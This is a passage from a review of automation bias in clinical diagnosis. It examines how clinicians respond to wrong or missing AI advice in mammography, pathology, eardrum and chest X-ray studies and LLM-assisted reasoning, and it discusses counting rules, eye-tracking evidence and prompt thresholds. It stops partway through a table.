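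### Suggested diagnoses and their explanations

Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested advice that was systematically wrong. They gave 457 hospital clinicians in the United States descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. They assessed two patients without AI and six with it. For three of the six, the predictions came from a deliberately biased model, which might, for example, predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. A random half of the clinicians also saw each prediction explained with a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

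Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 with them, but the difference between the two losses was not statistically significant. The heatmaps might have exposed the bias by highlighting parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease, but few clinicians seem to have benefited from this. Without heatmaps, it would take about four predictions from the standard model to make up for one from the biased model.

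An ordinary evaluation can also miss a bias of this kind. If a model is accurate for most patients but wrong for the very old, its average accuracy and that of its users may still look acceptable. Testers should therefore break down the results by patient group as well as by whether the advice was right.

*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) tested 259 primary care doctors and medical students in Sweden on photographs of children's eardrums. Participants decided whether each of 21 eardrums was normal, was acutely infected or had fluid behind it. They saw all the photographs first without advice, then immediately again in a new order with made-up AI probabilities for the three diagnoses. The highest probability went to the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and to a wrong one for three.

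Accuracy rose from 67% to 83% on the 18 photographs with correct advice and fell from 41% to 25% on the three with wrong advice. Participants had just seen the same photographs, so memory may have made both changes smaller. A general improvement with practice can't explain why accuracy rose on one set of photographs and fell on the other, but three photographs are too few to show how people respond to wrong advice in general.

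Very small numbers also weaken a preprint on autism, *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 21 clinicians each judged four children's records, two of them with software that highlighted relevant behaviours and suggested a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, trainees were never correct (none of four decisions), while fully trained clinicians were correct 66.67% of the time (four of six). The trained clinicians did worse when the software was right (56.25%), which is more likely to reflect the particular cases than any effect of the advice.

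### Numerical estimates in pathology

Advice can also be a number, and a clinician may move only part of the way towards it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories use this figure to judge whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for genetic testing. Participants made the estimates alone and then, two weeks later, with predictions from a real AI model. In each round, half of the images had a 10-second countdown to add time pressure.

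The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because direct DNA sequencing requires at least that share of tumour cells. They counted automation bias when a participant had been correct alone but switched to the wrong side after a wrong prediction. This happened in 38 of 560 aided decisions, or 7%. In another 29, participants switched from the wrong side to the right one after a correct prediction. Switching sides to follow the AI therefore introduced slightly more errors than it corrected, even though the AI reduced participants' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 under time pressure.

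Counting switches across a threshold misses smaller movements towards the advice. Researchers can measure these with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate).

Suppose a sample contains 10% tumour cells. A pathologist first estimates 10%, sees a prediction of 30% and settles on 20%. The weight is 0.5 and the error has grown from 0 to 10 points, but the study would not count this as automation bias because 20% is still below the threshold. If another pathologist goes from 24% to 26% on the same sample, the study would count it because the estimate crosses the threshold, even though it moves by only 2 points.

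On a version of this measure that runs from 0 to 1, participants averaged 0.51, so they gave the AI's number about as much weight as their own. This probably overstates the AI's influence. Even without AI, a second estimate would differ from the first, and it would tend to move towards an accurate prediction because both are close to the truth. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

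Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but no more frequent. It occurred in 19 of 280 decisions both with and without the countdown. With so few cases, the true rates could still differ by about four percentage points in either direction. The final estimates were wrong by an average of 27.8 points in the 19 switches under time pressure, compared with 19.4 in the 19 without it. The researchers did not test this difference for significance. If the switches are treated as independent, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 4 points lower under time pressure to 21 points higher, so the apparent increase in severity could be due to chance. The evidence that people relied more on the AI when hurried is firmer, because it uses nearly all the decisions. Average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017).

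### Advice from language models

A language model can give a diagnosis, the reasons for it and the next steps in a single answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors would notice mistakes in such answers. The doctors, in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. One group received recommendations without errors, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The protocol, *Trust or Verify*, lists an enrolment of 50 and specifies that graders should not know which group a doctor was in.

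Doctors given error-free recommendations scored an average of 84.9%, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.3 to 20.7). Wrong advice lowered scores even though all the doctors had received training. Because there was no untrained group, the trial cannot show whether the training helped.

There was also no group working without the model, so the 14-point gap combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. In Tsai's ECG trial, the same kind of comparison would have given a gap of about 24 points, with only nine due to the harm of bad advice.

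Scoring can also give the same weight to changes in diagnosis that carry different risks. In the registry entry reproduced by MedPath, a doctor's first-choice diagnosis earns 18 points if it is the most accurate, nine if it is a reasonable alternative and none if it is incorrect. Moving from the best answer to a reasonable alternative therefore loses as many points as moving from a reasonable alternative to a wrong diagnosis, though the second change is likely to be more dangerous. Reporting how many doctors gave each kind of answer would show which change occurred.

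People might trust a language model's fluent, confident writing more than a one-word label. Sánchez considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. An experiment could test it by giving one group of doctors a wrong diagnosis as a bare label and another group the same diagnosis in a well-written paragraph.

Doctors' confidence is a poor sign of whether advice has misled them. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a crossover study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without conversational AI. Their confidence rose with the AI even in cases where a correct answer became incorrect. In the eardrum experiment by Hedman and colleagues, average confidence on the three photographs with wrong advice stayed at 3.2 out of 6, while accuracy fell by 16 percentage points.

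### When the answer leaves out the diagnosis

A free-text answer has no clear counterpart to a missing prompt. A reader can see when a mammography tool has marked nothing on an image, but a language model almost always writes something. If its answer about a patient with chest pain discusses heart attack and pneumonia but leaves out a tear in the aorta, the doctor sees a full page of advice with nothing to show that a diagnosis is missing. The model may have left out the tear because it gave that diagnosis a low probability, or because the question didn't call for a list of possible causes. Every answer also omits hundreds of other diagnoses, nearly all of them correctly.

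Researchers can still create a missing prompt by deciding beforehand which diagnosis a safe answer must mention. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* used a simple version of this design with an older kind of tool. Twenty-two physicians read 16 case descriptions. Eleven of the physicians also saw an AI's list of its ten most likely diagnoses for each case, and the other 11 did not. In eight cases, the correct diagnosis was not on the list. The group without the list shows how often physicians think of that diagnosis unaided.

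However, a list of ten wrong diagnoses does more than omit the right one. It also suggests ten others, so it resembles an incorrectly marked cancer. To separate the two effects, an experiment with a language model could randomise doctors to four versions of each case:

- no advice;
- an answer that includes the correct diagnosis among several possibilities;
- the same answer with only that diagnosis removed;
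- the same answer with a plausible wrong diagnosis in its place.

The outcome would be whether the doctor names the missing diagnosis or orders the test that would find it. Suppose 60% do so without advice, 85% with the full answer, 45% when the advice omits the diagnosis, and 35% when it gives a wrong one instead. Compared with no advice, the omission lowers the rate by 15 percentage points, and the wrong suggestion lowers it by another 10. Comparing the omission only with the full answer would show a loss of 40 points, but 25 of those are the benefit of good advice.

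An experiment on how a model's omissions affect doctors must use fixed answers. In a live conversation, a doctor who already suspects a torn aorta may ask about it, and the model will then discuss it. The diagnosis will be missing mainly from the conversations of doctors who had not thought of it, so the model will appear to have made them miss a diagnosis they would have missed anyway. Fixed answers avoid this problem but prevent follow-up questions, which may be how doctors discover omissions in practice. A second experiment with live conversations could measure how often doctors discover omissions this way.

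### How the counting rule changes the rate

The eardrum experiment is reported in enough detail to apply several counting rules to the same decisions. The 259 participants made 777 decisions about the three photographs with wrong advice. They had been right when working alone in 322 of these, and with the wrong advice they switched to a wrong answer in 174 and stayed right in 148. They had been wrong alone in the other 455, and with the advice they stayed wrong in 411 and switched to the right answer in 44.

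| What is counted | Similar measure used by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, out of all decisions with wrong advice | Lindow and colleagues | 585/777 = 75% |
| Switches from right to wrong, out of decisions that were right alone and had wrong advice | | 174/322 = 54% |
| Switches from right to wrong, out of all decisions with wrong advice | | 174/777 = 22% |
| Increase in wrong answers compared with no advice | *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* | 130/777 = 17 points |
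| Switches from right to wrong, out of all aided decisions | Rosbach and colleagues | 174/5,439 = 3% |
| Switches from right to wrong, divided by right answers kept | Hedman and colleagues | 174/148 = 1.2 |

The 75% figure is the least informative about the tool's effect, because in most of those decisions the participants had been wrong before they saw the advice. It may also overstate how often participants agreed with the AI, because with three possible diagnoses, a participant could reject the AI's wrong answer and choose the other wrong one.

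The 3% is low mainly because the advice was usually right, and the denominator includes the 18 photographs with no wrong advice to follow. The 7% in the pathology study has the same problem. If the AI had been on the wrong side of the threshold in a quarter of those 560 decisions, the 38 switches would be 27% of the decisions in which automation bias was possible. A lower rate in another study might therefore mean only that its tool made fewer mistakes.

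Counting switches also treats ordinary inconsistency as an effect of the tool. In the eardrum experiment, 284 decisions went from right to wrong even though the AI's advice was right, about 9% of those in which participant and AI had agreed. The true figure may be lower, because the published counts for these 18 photographs imply an accuracy of 78% with advice, but the paper reports 83%. Some of the 174 switches under wrong advice would presumably have happened anyway. The increase in wrong answers is less affected by this inconsistency, because random changes from wrong to right partly offset those from right to wrong.

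The choice of rule can reverse a conclusion about who is most at risk. Hedman and colleagues report that wrong advice misled less experienced doctors more often, because their ratio of switches to right answers kept was 1.2, compared with 0.9 for doctors with at least 11 years' experience. But the experienced doctors lost more accuracy on the three photographs because they had more right answers to begin with. Their accuracy fell 20 points, from 56% to 36%, while that of doctors with five years' experience or less fell 16 points, from 40% to 24%.

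The increase in wrong answers is the most useful figure for a hospital deciding whether to use a tool, provided the study reports it separately for missing and false advice. The share of right answers lost is more useful for comparing how well different clinicians resist bad advice. Readers can calculate either figure if the study publishes counts for every combination of whether the clinician was right alone, whether the advice was right and whether the final decision was right.

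## Finding out why clinicians follow a wrong or silent tool

A radiologist who misses a cancer that the tool left unmarked may never have looked at that part of the image, may have looked at the cancer without noticing anything wrong, or may have noticed it and decided it was harmless because it had no mark. These mistakes need different remedies. Making radiologists search the whole image before they see any marks could help those who would otherwise skip part of it, but not those who find the cancer and then dismiss it.

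The question is narrower for false prompts, because readers almost always look at a marked spot. A needless recall therefore usually means that the mark raised their suspicion, or that they acted on it without believing it, for instance to avoid legal blame.

### Telling the explanations apart

Eye-tracking researchers sort missed cancers into search, recognition and decision errors by how long the reader looked at the cancer.

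| Type of error | Gaze on the cancer | Reader's opinion of the spot |
|---|---|---|
| Search error | None | None, because the reader never looked there |
| Recognition error | Brief | None, because nothing seemed wrong |
| Decision error | Long or repeated | Noticed, but judged harmless |

The usual dividing line between a brief look and a long one is about a second.

Readers make all three kinds of error even without a tool, so researchers have to compare the number of each with and without it. Suppose a tool fails to mark 100 cancers. Readers working alone miss 30 of them: 10 through search errors, 8 through recognition errors and 12 through decision errors. With the tool they miss 50, and the numbers rise to 12, 9 and 29. Decision errors account for 17 of the 20 extra misses.

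Gaze is an imperfect guide to what a reader noticed. People pick up some information from the edge of their vision, so a reader may reject a faint shadow without looking straight at it. *How Do Radiologists Use the Human Search Engine?* (Wolfe, Evans and colleagues, 2016) treats the use of such image-wide information as one of the main questions about how radiologists search. Asking readers where they looked cannot replace an eye tracker. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* cites an experiment in which people examined a scene for three seconds and then tried to mark where their eyes had been. They were no more accurate than when they were guessing.

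Suspicion ratings can help show whether a reader overlooked a cancer or misjudged it. A reader who circles a cancer and rates it "probably benign" must have seen it. At the end of a session, researchers could also point to each missed cancer along with several harmless spots and ask how suspicious each looks, with the tool's output still on the screen. A reader who now wants to recall the woman probably overlooked the cancer the first time, while one who still calls it harmless more likely misjudged it.

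If a study includes enough healthy women, recall decisions alone can hint at whether readers are skipping suspicious places or applying a stricter cutoff. Suppose readers working alone recall 70% of women with unmarked cancers and 10% of healthy women with unmarked images, and the tool lowers the 70% to 52.5%. If readers are skipping a quarter of the suspicious places, false recalls should also fall by a quarter, to 7.5%. If they look everywhere but apply a stricter cutoff, signal detection theory predicts a steeper fall, to about 4% (assuming normal curves with equal spread). In the 2004 experiment by Alberdi's group, recalls for unmarked cancers fell from 46% to 21%, and recalls of healthy women with unmarked images fell from 12% to 6%. Skipping would give 5.5% and a stricter cutoff 3%, so the result fits skipping slightly better. This is at most a hint, because different people read with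 and without the tool, and there were only 18 such healthy women.

### Whether readers search less of the image

Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012), in *When and Why Might a Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?*, tracked the eyes of 47 lay observers as they looked for a target among distractors. Some had a simulated aid that marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors. With the aid, observers examined less of the image and missed more of the unmarked targets. In a second experiment, the marks indicated what an item was instead of where the target might be. Observers again examined less of the image but did not miss significantly more unmarked targets, so searching less is not enough by itself to cause more misses.

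Radiologists also search less when they have a tool. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tracked 12 breast screening radiologists as they read 150 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, with and without a commercial AI. The AI scored each suspicious region from 1 to 100.

| | Without AI | With AI | p-value |
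|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the breast covered by the reader's gaze | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |
| Time looking at the area of the cancer | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | 0.006 |
| Time before first looking at it | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | 0.13 |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | 0.33 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | 0.06 |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | 0.46 |

The radiologists also became better at ranking women with cancer above women without it. The AUC, which is the probability that they would rank a random pair of such women correctly, rose from 0.93 to 0.97 (p < 0.001). Gommers and colleagues call the new pattern a more efficient search, and for these cases as a whole it was. But the averages cover every case, and the AI was presumably right on most of them. Looking longer at marked areas and less at the rest of the breast saves effort when the marks are right, but it could make a reader miss a cancer elsewhere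 when they are wrong. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to report gaze separately for the cancers that the AI missed.

The fall in coverage, about 14% of the unaided figure, also looks too small to explain the losses found elsewhere. Readers tested by Taib and colleagues lost 45% of the AI-missed cancers they had found alone. If detection depended on the eyes landing on a cancer by chance, a 14% cut in coverage would have lowered those readers' sensitivity from 71% to about 61%, but it fell to 39%. This comparison mixes two tools and two groups of readers. It also treats gaze as random, although Gommers's radiologists covered only a ninth of the breast and still found four cancers in five. Readers may cut their search far more on images that the AI scores as normal. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Jessie Gommers says that low scores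 probably reassured the radiologists and helped them move faster through clearly normal cases. A missed cancer with a low score would get the same quick reading. However, when Taib's group examined readings of cancers the tool had missed, the number of fixations changed by less than one per reading.

In a British study of CT colonography, a scan that looks for growths in the bowel, computer marks drew readers' attention to the growths sooner but made them spend longer on each scan, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention*.

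Hiding a tool's marks until the reader has finished an unaided search may not preserve the reader's usual search, because readers who know that marks are coming may put less effort into it. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* argues for showing the marks later, so that radiologists can carry out their habitual search first, because marks shown from the beginning may change how they search. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) tested whether expecting marks reduces effort in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, in which 52 non-experts looked for clusters of bright specks in 100 synthetic images with and without a tool. In the sessions with the tool, observers covered significantly less of the image before the marks appeared than they did in the sessions without it.

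Despite the shorter first search, observers found many more of the targets that the tool marked, and the number of unmarked targets they found did not change significantly (p = 0.38). They may have made up for the shorter search when they looked again with the marks on. Or the loss may have been too small for the experiment to detect, or limited to the hardest targets. The shorter first search is still a further reason not to treat an opinion recorded just before the marks appear as an unaided reading.

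### When the target is rare

People miss more targets when targets are rare, with or without a tool. *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) describes two explanations. Eye-tracking shows that people often stop searching before their gaze reaches a rare target. Other experiments suggest that people become less willing to report a target, although they can still distinguish targets from non-targets as well as when targets are common.

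A tool may add to the problem, because cancers are even rarer among the images it leaves unmarked. Kunar and colleagues pasted pictures of real masses onto normal mammograms and trained young volunteers, 24 in each experiment, to find them. In some experiments a red box marked some of the images, and the volunteers knew that it would usually, but not always, contain the mass if there was one. In the easier task they looked for one cancer they had already seen, and in the harder task they looked for any of eight masses, four cancerous and four benign. The table gives the percentage of cancers they missed.

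| Task and share of images with a target | No tool | Box on the cancer | Box elsewhere | Tool in use but no box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One known cancer, 50% | 0.7 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| One known cancer, 2% | 10.2 | 5.6 | 14.8 | 25.8 |
| Eight possible masses, 50% | 8.5 | 2.1 | 24.8 | 13.5 |
| Eight possible masses, 4% | 20.0 | 3.0 | 24.4 | 16.3 |

A missing box had the largest effect when participants were looking for one rare cancer. They missed 25.8% of the cancers that the tool had not marked, while a separate group with no tool missed 10.2%. Cancer appeared in one in 50 of the images shown to the group without a tool, but in only about one in 188 (20 of 3,750) of the unmarked images shown to the group with it. Participants with the tool therefore had much less reason to search an unmarked image. They took an average of 0.67 seconds to decide that an unmarked normal image was clear,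 compared with 0.93 seconds for the group without a tool.

Boredom or fatigue, rather than the boxes, may explain part of the difference, because the group with the tool judged 5,000 images in the rare-target condition and the other group judged 1,000. The group with the tool also had a higher false alarm rate on unmarked images, at 2.0% compared with 0.2%. Carelessness could increase false alarms, but a shorter search or a stricter cutoff would not.

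Kunar and colleagues conclude that people miss more masses when the tool fails, with or without a misplaced box, than when they have no tool. The last row of the table is an exception. When participants searched for eight possible masses and targets were rare, those with the tool missed slightly fewer unmarked cancers (16.3%) than those without it (20.0%). But they also reported a mass on 32.2% of the unmarked normal images, compared with 13.1% for the group without the tool. They caught more cancers mainly because they reported masses far more often, so the lower miss rate isn't evidence that they searched well.

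False boxes also misled people more when they were unsure what they were looking for. When participants searched for one known cancer, the boxes made no significant difference to false alarms. When they searched for any of eight possible masses and targets were rare, they reported a mass on 47.0% of the normal images with a box and 32.2% of those without one. As with the radiologists in the experiments on false prompts, the effect depended largely on whether people could tell that the marked spot was harmless.

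Participants in the harder task also had to classify each mass they found as benign or cancerous. They correctly classified 73.7% of the cancers they found when the image had no box, but only 60.1% when the box was somewhere else. These participants had noticed the mass, so a shortened search can't explain why they called it benign. If anything, the cancers they noticed despite a misplaced box should have been the more obvious ones. Kunar and colleagues suggest that participants may have assumed that any mass outside the box was probably harmless. When a later group did the same task with targets on half the images, the gap was smaller (81.1% with no box and 72.2% with a misplaced one).

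These volunteers spent about a second on each image and had only brief training, so we can't assume the percentages apply to radiologists. But the experiments show that a misplaced prompt can change both what people find and how they interpret it.

### When it is reasonable to trust a blank image

A reader who dismisses a shadow because it has no mark may be reasoning correctly. Suppose a tool leaves 10% of cancers and 50% of normal cases unmarked. The likelihood ratio of a missing mark is then 0.2 (10% divided by 50%), so the reader should multiply the odds of cancer by 0.2 when the tool marks nothing.

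If a tool marks 90% of cancers and 50% of cancer-free cases, a mark has a likelihood ratio of 1.8 (90% divided by 50%) and a missing mark has one of 0.2 (10% divided by 50%). For a reader who puts the chance of cancer at 10%, a mark raises it to only about 17%, while a missing mark lowers it to about 2.2%. This imbalance may be one reason why experienced readers dismiss false marks but still miss unmarked cancers.

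The calculation assumes that the tool marks 90% of the cancers that look like this one. Tools tend to do better on obvious cancers. If this one marks 98% of obvious cancers and 50% of subtle ones, and a sixth of all cancers are subtle, it still marks 90% overall, but subtle cancers make up five-sixths of those it misses. For a subtle cancer, the likelihood ratio of a missing mark is 50% divided by 50%, or 1, so the missing mark should change nothing. (This assumes that the tool also leaves half of the harmless shadows that look like subtle cancers unmarked. If it leaves 70% of them unmarked, the ratio is about 0.7, and the reader should lower the estimate slightly.)

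For example, there might be 1,000 shadows, 100 of them cancers, and a reader working alone would consider each shadow 10% likely to be cancer.

| | Unmarked cancers | Unmarked harmless shadows | Chance of cancer if unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool marks 90% of the cancers | 10 | 450 | 2.2% |
| Tool marks 50% of the cancers | 50 | 450 | 10% |

A reader who dismisses every unmarked shadow spares 450 women a recall in each row, but misses 10 cancers in the first row and 50 in the second. Dismissing unmarked shadows may be sensible on average, but it causes harm when the cancer is subtle. Readers are most likely to rely on the rule in those cases, because they don't need help with obvious cancers.

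How much harm follows depends on whether the tool tends to miss the same cancers as its readers. In the Taylor trial, the tool and the reader working alone both missed the cancer in 14.3% of readings, compared with about 6% if their misses had been unrelated. In Tsai's ECG trial, by contrast, residents working unaided scored about the same whether the computer's interpretation was right or wrong. Advice whose errors are unrelated to the clinician's adds more to what the clinician already knows, and clinicians are more often right to give it substantial weight.

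If readers who rely on the tool's published accuracy make a mistake, it is to treat a missing mark as equally strong evidence against every kind of cancer. Few have the figures to weigh it differently. A manufacturer can provide those figures by reporting the tool's sensitivity separately for cancers that readers usually find on their own and cancers they often miss.

### Radiologists who give the AI too little weight

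Other evidence suggests that radiologists trust AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to judge chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The radiologists gave the probability of two broad types of abnormality, one in the lungs and one around the heart. Averaged opinions of five experienced chest radiologists served as the right answers. (The study by Yu and colleagues described earlier is a further analysis of data from this project, so the two do not count as independent evidence.)

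The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and the best combination of AI and human judgement would have been more accurate than 86% of them. Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI was confident that the abnormality was absent. It got worse when the AI was uncertain, or when the radiologists were already confident without the AI that nothing was wrong.

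Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how radiologists combine the two sources of evidence:

log odds with the AI = *b* × log likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction + *d* × log odds without the AI

An ideal radiologist would have *b* = *d* = 1 and use a likelihood ratio that counts only what the AI adds to what the radiologist has already seen. Agarwal and colleagues define automation bias as *b* > *d* and automation neglect as *b* < *d*. Using the 68 radiologists who judged the same patients with and without the AI, they estimated *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.88. A prediction that should have multiplied the odds by 10 therefore multiplied them by only about 1.8.

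This neglect alone would have made the AI less helpful but never harmful, because a radiologist who moves part of the way in the right direction still ends up closer to the right answer. The harm came from a second mistake. In the best-fitting version of the model, radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. The data showed this overlap, because among patients with the same correct diagnosis, radiologists who had not seen the AI's prediction were more suspicious of X-rays that the AI scored higher.

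Ignoring the overlap can push an estimate the wrong way. Suppose a radiologist notices a hazy patch and the AI gives a probability of 30%. If the abnormality is uncommon, 30% seems high, and the radiologist becomes more suspicious. But the AI's prediction probably already reflects the same patch, and 30% may be low for patches like this one, in which case the radiologist should become less suspicious. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, whereas the best use of the information would have lowered them.

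Agarwal and colleagues tested the explanation by grouping cases by what it predicted. Seeing the AI's prediction reduced radiologists' average error by 9.5 percentage points in cases where ignoring the overlap should still have moved them in the right direction without overshooting. It increased their error by 4.2 points in cases where ignoring the overlap should have moved them in the wrong direction. The researchers also considered whether radiologists only revise their estimates upwards, perhaps because they fear liability if they rule something out. That can't be the whole explanation, because the radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent.

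The average effects come from a randomised experiment, so they are better supported than the two weights, which come from a model that Agarwal and colleagues did not register in advance. The model assumes that the probabilities radiologists reported capture everything in their reading that overlaps with the AI's. The right answers were expert opinions rather than confirmed diagnoses, although other ways of constructing them gave similar results. The AI displayed a number for every patient, so the study cannot show how much weight radiologists give to a missing mark.

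### How one reader can trust a tool too much and too little

Radiology Today quotes Pranav Rajpurkar, a researcher on Agarwal's study, as saying that radiologists sometimes defer too much to AI and sometimes discount its valid findings. Some of this may be because different radiologists make different errors, since they varied in how much weight they gave the AI, and 48% did better with it than without it. But the same person can make both errors while giving the tool the same weight.

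Suppose a reader thinks a shadow is 10% likely to be cancer, then sees that the tool has not marked it. The reader knows the tool's overall accuracy but, like Agarwal's radiologists, gives its output a weight of 0.26. For simplicity, assume the reader gives full weight to their own opinion. The missing mark's likelihood ratio of 0.2 then has the effect of 0.2 to the power of 0.26, or about 0.66, and the estimate falls from 10% to 6.8%.

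| | Correct estimate | Reader's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool marks 90% of cancers like this one | 2.2% | 6.8% | Automation neglect |
| Tool marks 50% of cancers like this one | 10% | 6.8% | Automation bias |

Agarwal's definition compares the weight given to the tool with the weight given to the reader's own opinion, so this reader shows automation neglect in both rows. In the second row, however, the missing mark deserved no weight, and the reader still lowered the estimate. A researcher who measured only the average weight would describe the reader as too sceptical of the tool and would overlook this error on subtle cancers.

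Whether such an error affects the patient depends on the reader's cutoff for recall. With a cutoff of 8%, the reader sends home the woman with the unmarked subtle shadow, although a correct estimate of 10% would have led to a recall. With a cutoff of 5%, the reader recalls her, but also recalls women in the first row whom they would have sent home with a correct estimate of 2.2%. Small changes in belief can therefore cause large changes in recall when many cases lie close to the cutoff, as in a test set made up largely of ambiguous cancers. This may explain why radiologists barely moved towards an AI's probabilities in one experiment, yet in another missed a third or more of the unmarked cancers they would otherwise have found. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by measuring suspicion, gaze and recall for the same readers on the same unmarked cancers.

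## Choosing how many prompts to show and when to withhold them

Lowering a tool's threshold, the score above which it shows a mark, leaves fewer cancers unmarked but puts marks on more healthy women's images. Designers can reduce this trade-off by showing how strong each mark is or by withholding outputs that are likely to be wrong, but clinicians can misread both the displayed strength and the missing outputs.

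### Two thresholds compared

Take the screening example from the first section, with 60 cancers among 10,000 women. At threshold A, the tool marks 90% of cancers and 40% of normal cases. At a lower threshold, B, it marks 95% and 60%. For illustration, suppose that a missing prompt lowers readers' sensitivity by 25 percentage points, the uncorrected loss on unmarked cancers in the 2004 experiment by Alberdi's group. Suppose also that each falsely marked case takes five extra seconds to read. (Taib's readers took nine seconds longer over cases with four or more prompts than over cases with none.)

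| Illustrative figures | Threshold A | Threshold B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked cancers | 6 | 3 | −3 |
| Cancers that readers miss because of a missing prompt | 1.5 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| Healthy women with marks | 3,976 | 5,964 | +1,988 |
| Extra reading time for false marks | 5.5 hours | 8.3 hours | +2.8 hours |

The apparently favorable tradeoff of less than three hours of reading to prevent 0.75 missed cancers depends heavily on the assumed 25-point loss in sensitivity. In the Taylor trial, sensitivity on the cancers the tool missed fell by only 2.3 points. With that smaller loss, threshold B would prevent one missed cancer for every 145,000 women screened.

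The calculation also assumes that false marks do no harm beyond taking up time. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists judged 120 cases with and without an older tool that placed an average of 2.8 marks on each. The marks raised the share of women with cancer who were recalled from 32.2% to 42.1%, and the share of women without cancer who were recalled from 16.9% to 23.9%. On the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, the radiologists became more willing to recall women but hardly any better at telling the two groups apart, so they could have achieved almost the same result without the tool by lowering their own cutoff for recall.

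*Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) gives a rough ceiling for the extra recalls. Eight British screening readers used a CAD tool on about 10,000 old mammograms, few of which showed cancer. In a sample of healthy women, they recalled about 7% of those with marks and 1.6% of those without. The tool drew larger marks for higher scores, and the readers recalled 4.6% of the healthy women with only small marks. Lowering a threshold adds low-scoring marks, so the relevant comparison is between 4.6% and 1.6%. If the marks caused the whole difference, threshold B would add about 60 needless recalls. They probably caused only part of it, because the tool tends to mark images that already look suspicious.

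The women whom only threshold B marks include three with cancer and 1,988 without. That is one cancer in 664 women, compared with one in 167 among everyone screened, so a score in this range is evidence against cancer, even though the reader sees it as a warning. The mark can still help by drawing the reader's eye to a place they would have skipped, but it gives them no reason to be more suspicious of what they find there.

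### Why each missing prompt may cost more

The table uses the same 25-point loss for both thresholds, but a missing mark is more convincing at threshold B, where the tool is more sensitive. A missing mark divides the odds of cancer by six at threshold A and by eight at threshold B, according to the likelihood ratios in the previous section. A reader who thinks a shadow is 10% likely to be cancer should therefore lower that estimate to 1.8% at threshold A and 1.4% at threshold B. Experience with the tool would also make a missing mark more convincing at threshold B, since cancer is present in about one in 1,300 unmarked cases there, compared with one in 1,000 at threshold A.

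If the loss per missing prompt doubled to 50 points, the three unmarked cancers at threshold B would lead to 1.5 misses, and lowering the threshold would have no benefit. A rise that large seems unlikely, though a smaller one could well reduce the benefit. In the 2004 experiment, readers without the tool found only 46% of the unmarked cancers, so missing prompts could not have lowered detection by 50 points. The cancers that still score below a lower threshold are also likely to be especially hard to see, so readers would find fewer of them even without the tool.

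The effect on marked cancers could matter more. A mark multiplies the odds of cancer by 2.25 at threshold A but by 1.6 at threshold B. Readers who learn that marks are weaker evidence of cancer may dismiss true ones, as Sossavi's second readers did with 13 cancers. Threshold B marks 57 cancers, so a fall of 1.3 percentage points in readers' sensitivity on them would mean 0.75 more missed cancers, enough to cancel the saving.

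To measure these effects, researchers would have to show the same readers the same cases at several thresholds. Poller, Zheng and colleagues used a similar design to examine how well a radiologist found unmarked abnormalities. They simulated sensitivities of 90% and 50%, with either 0.5 or 2 false marks per image. But this analysis included only one reader, which is too few to set a threshold.

### Marks that show how strong the evidence is

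A graded mark uses size, colour or a number to show how far a finding exceeded the threshold, while a single-level mark looks the same for every finding that passed. Suppose the tool marks every case that passes threshold B, using a strong mark if the case would also pass threshold A and a weak mark if it wouldn't. A reader who starts with an estimate of 10% should then revise it as follows.

| Display | What the reader sees | Likelihood ratio | Revised estimate |
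|---|---|---|---|
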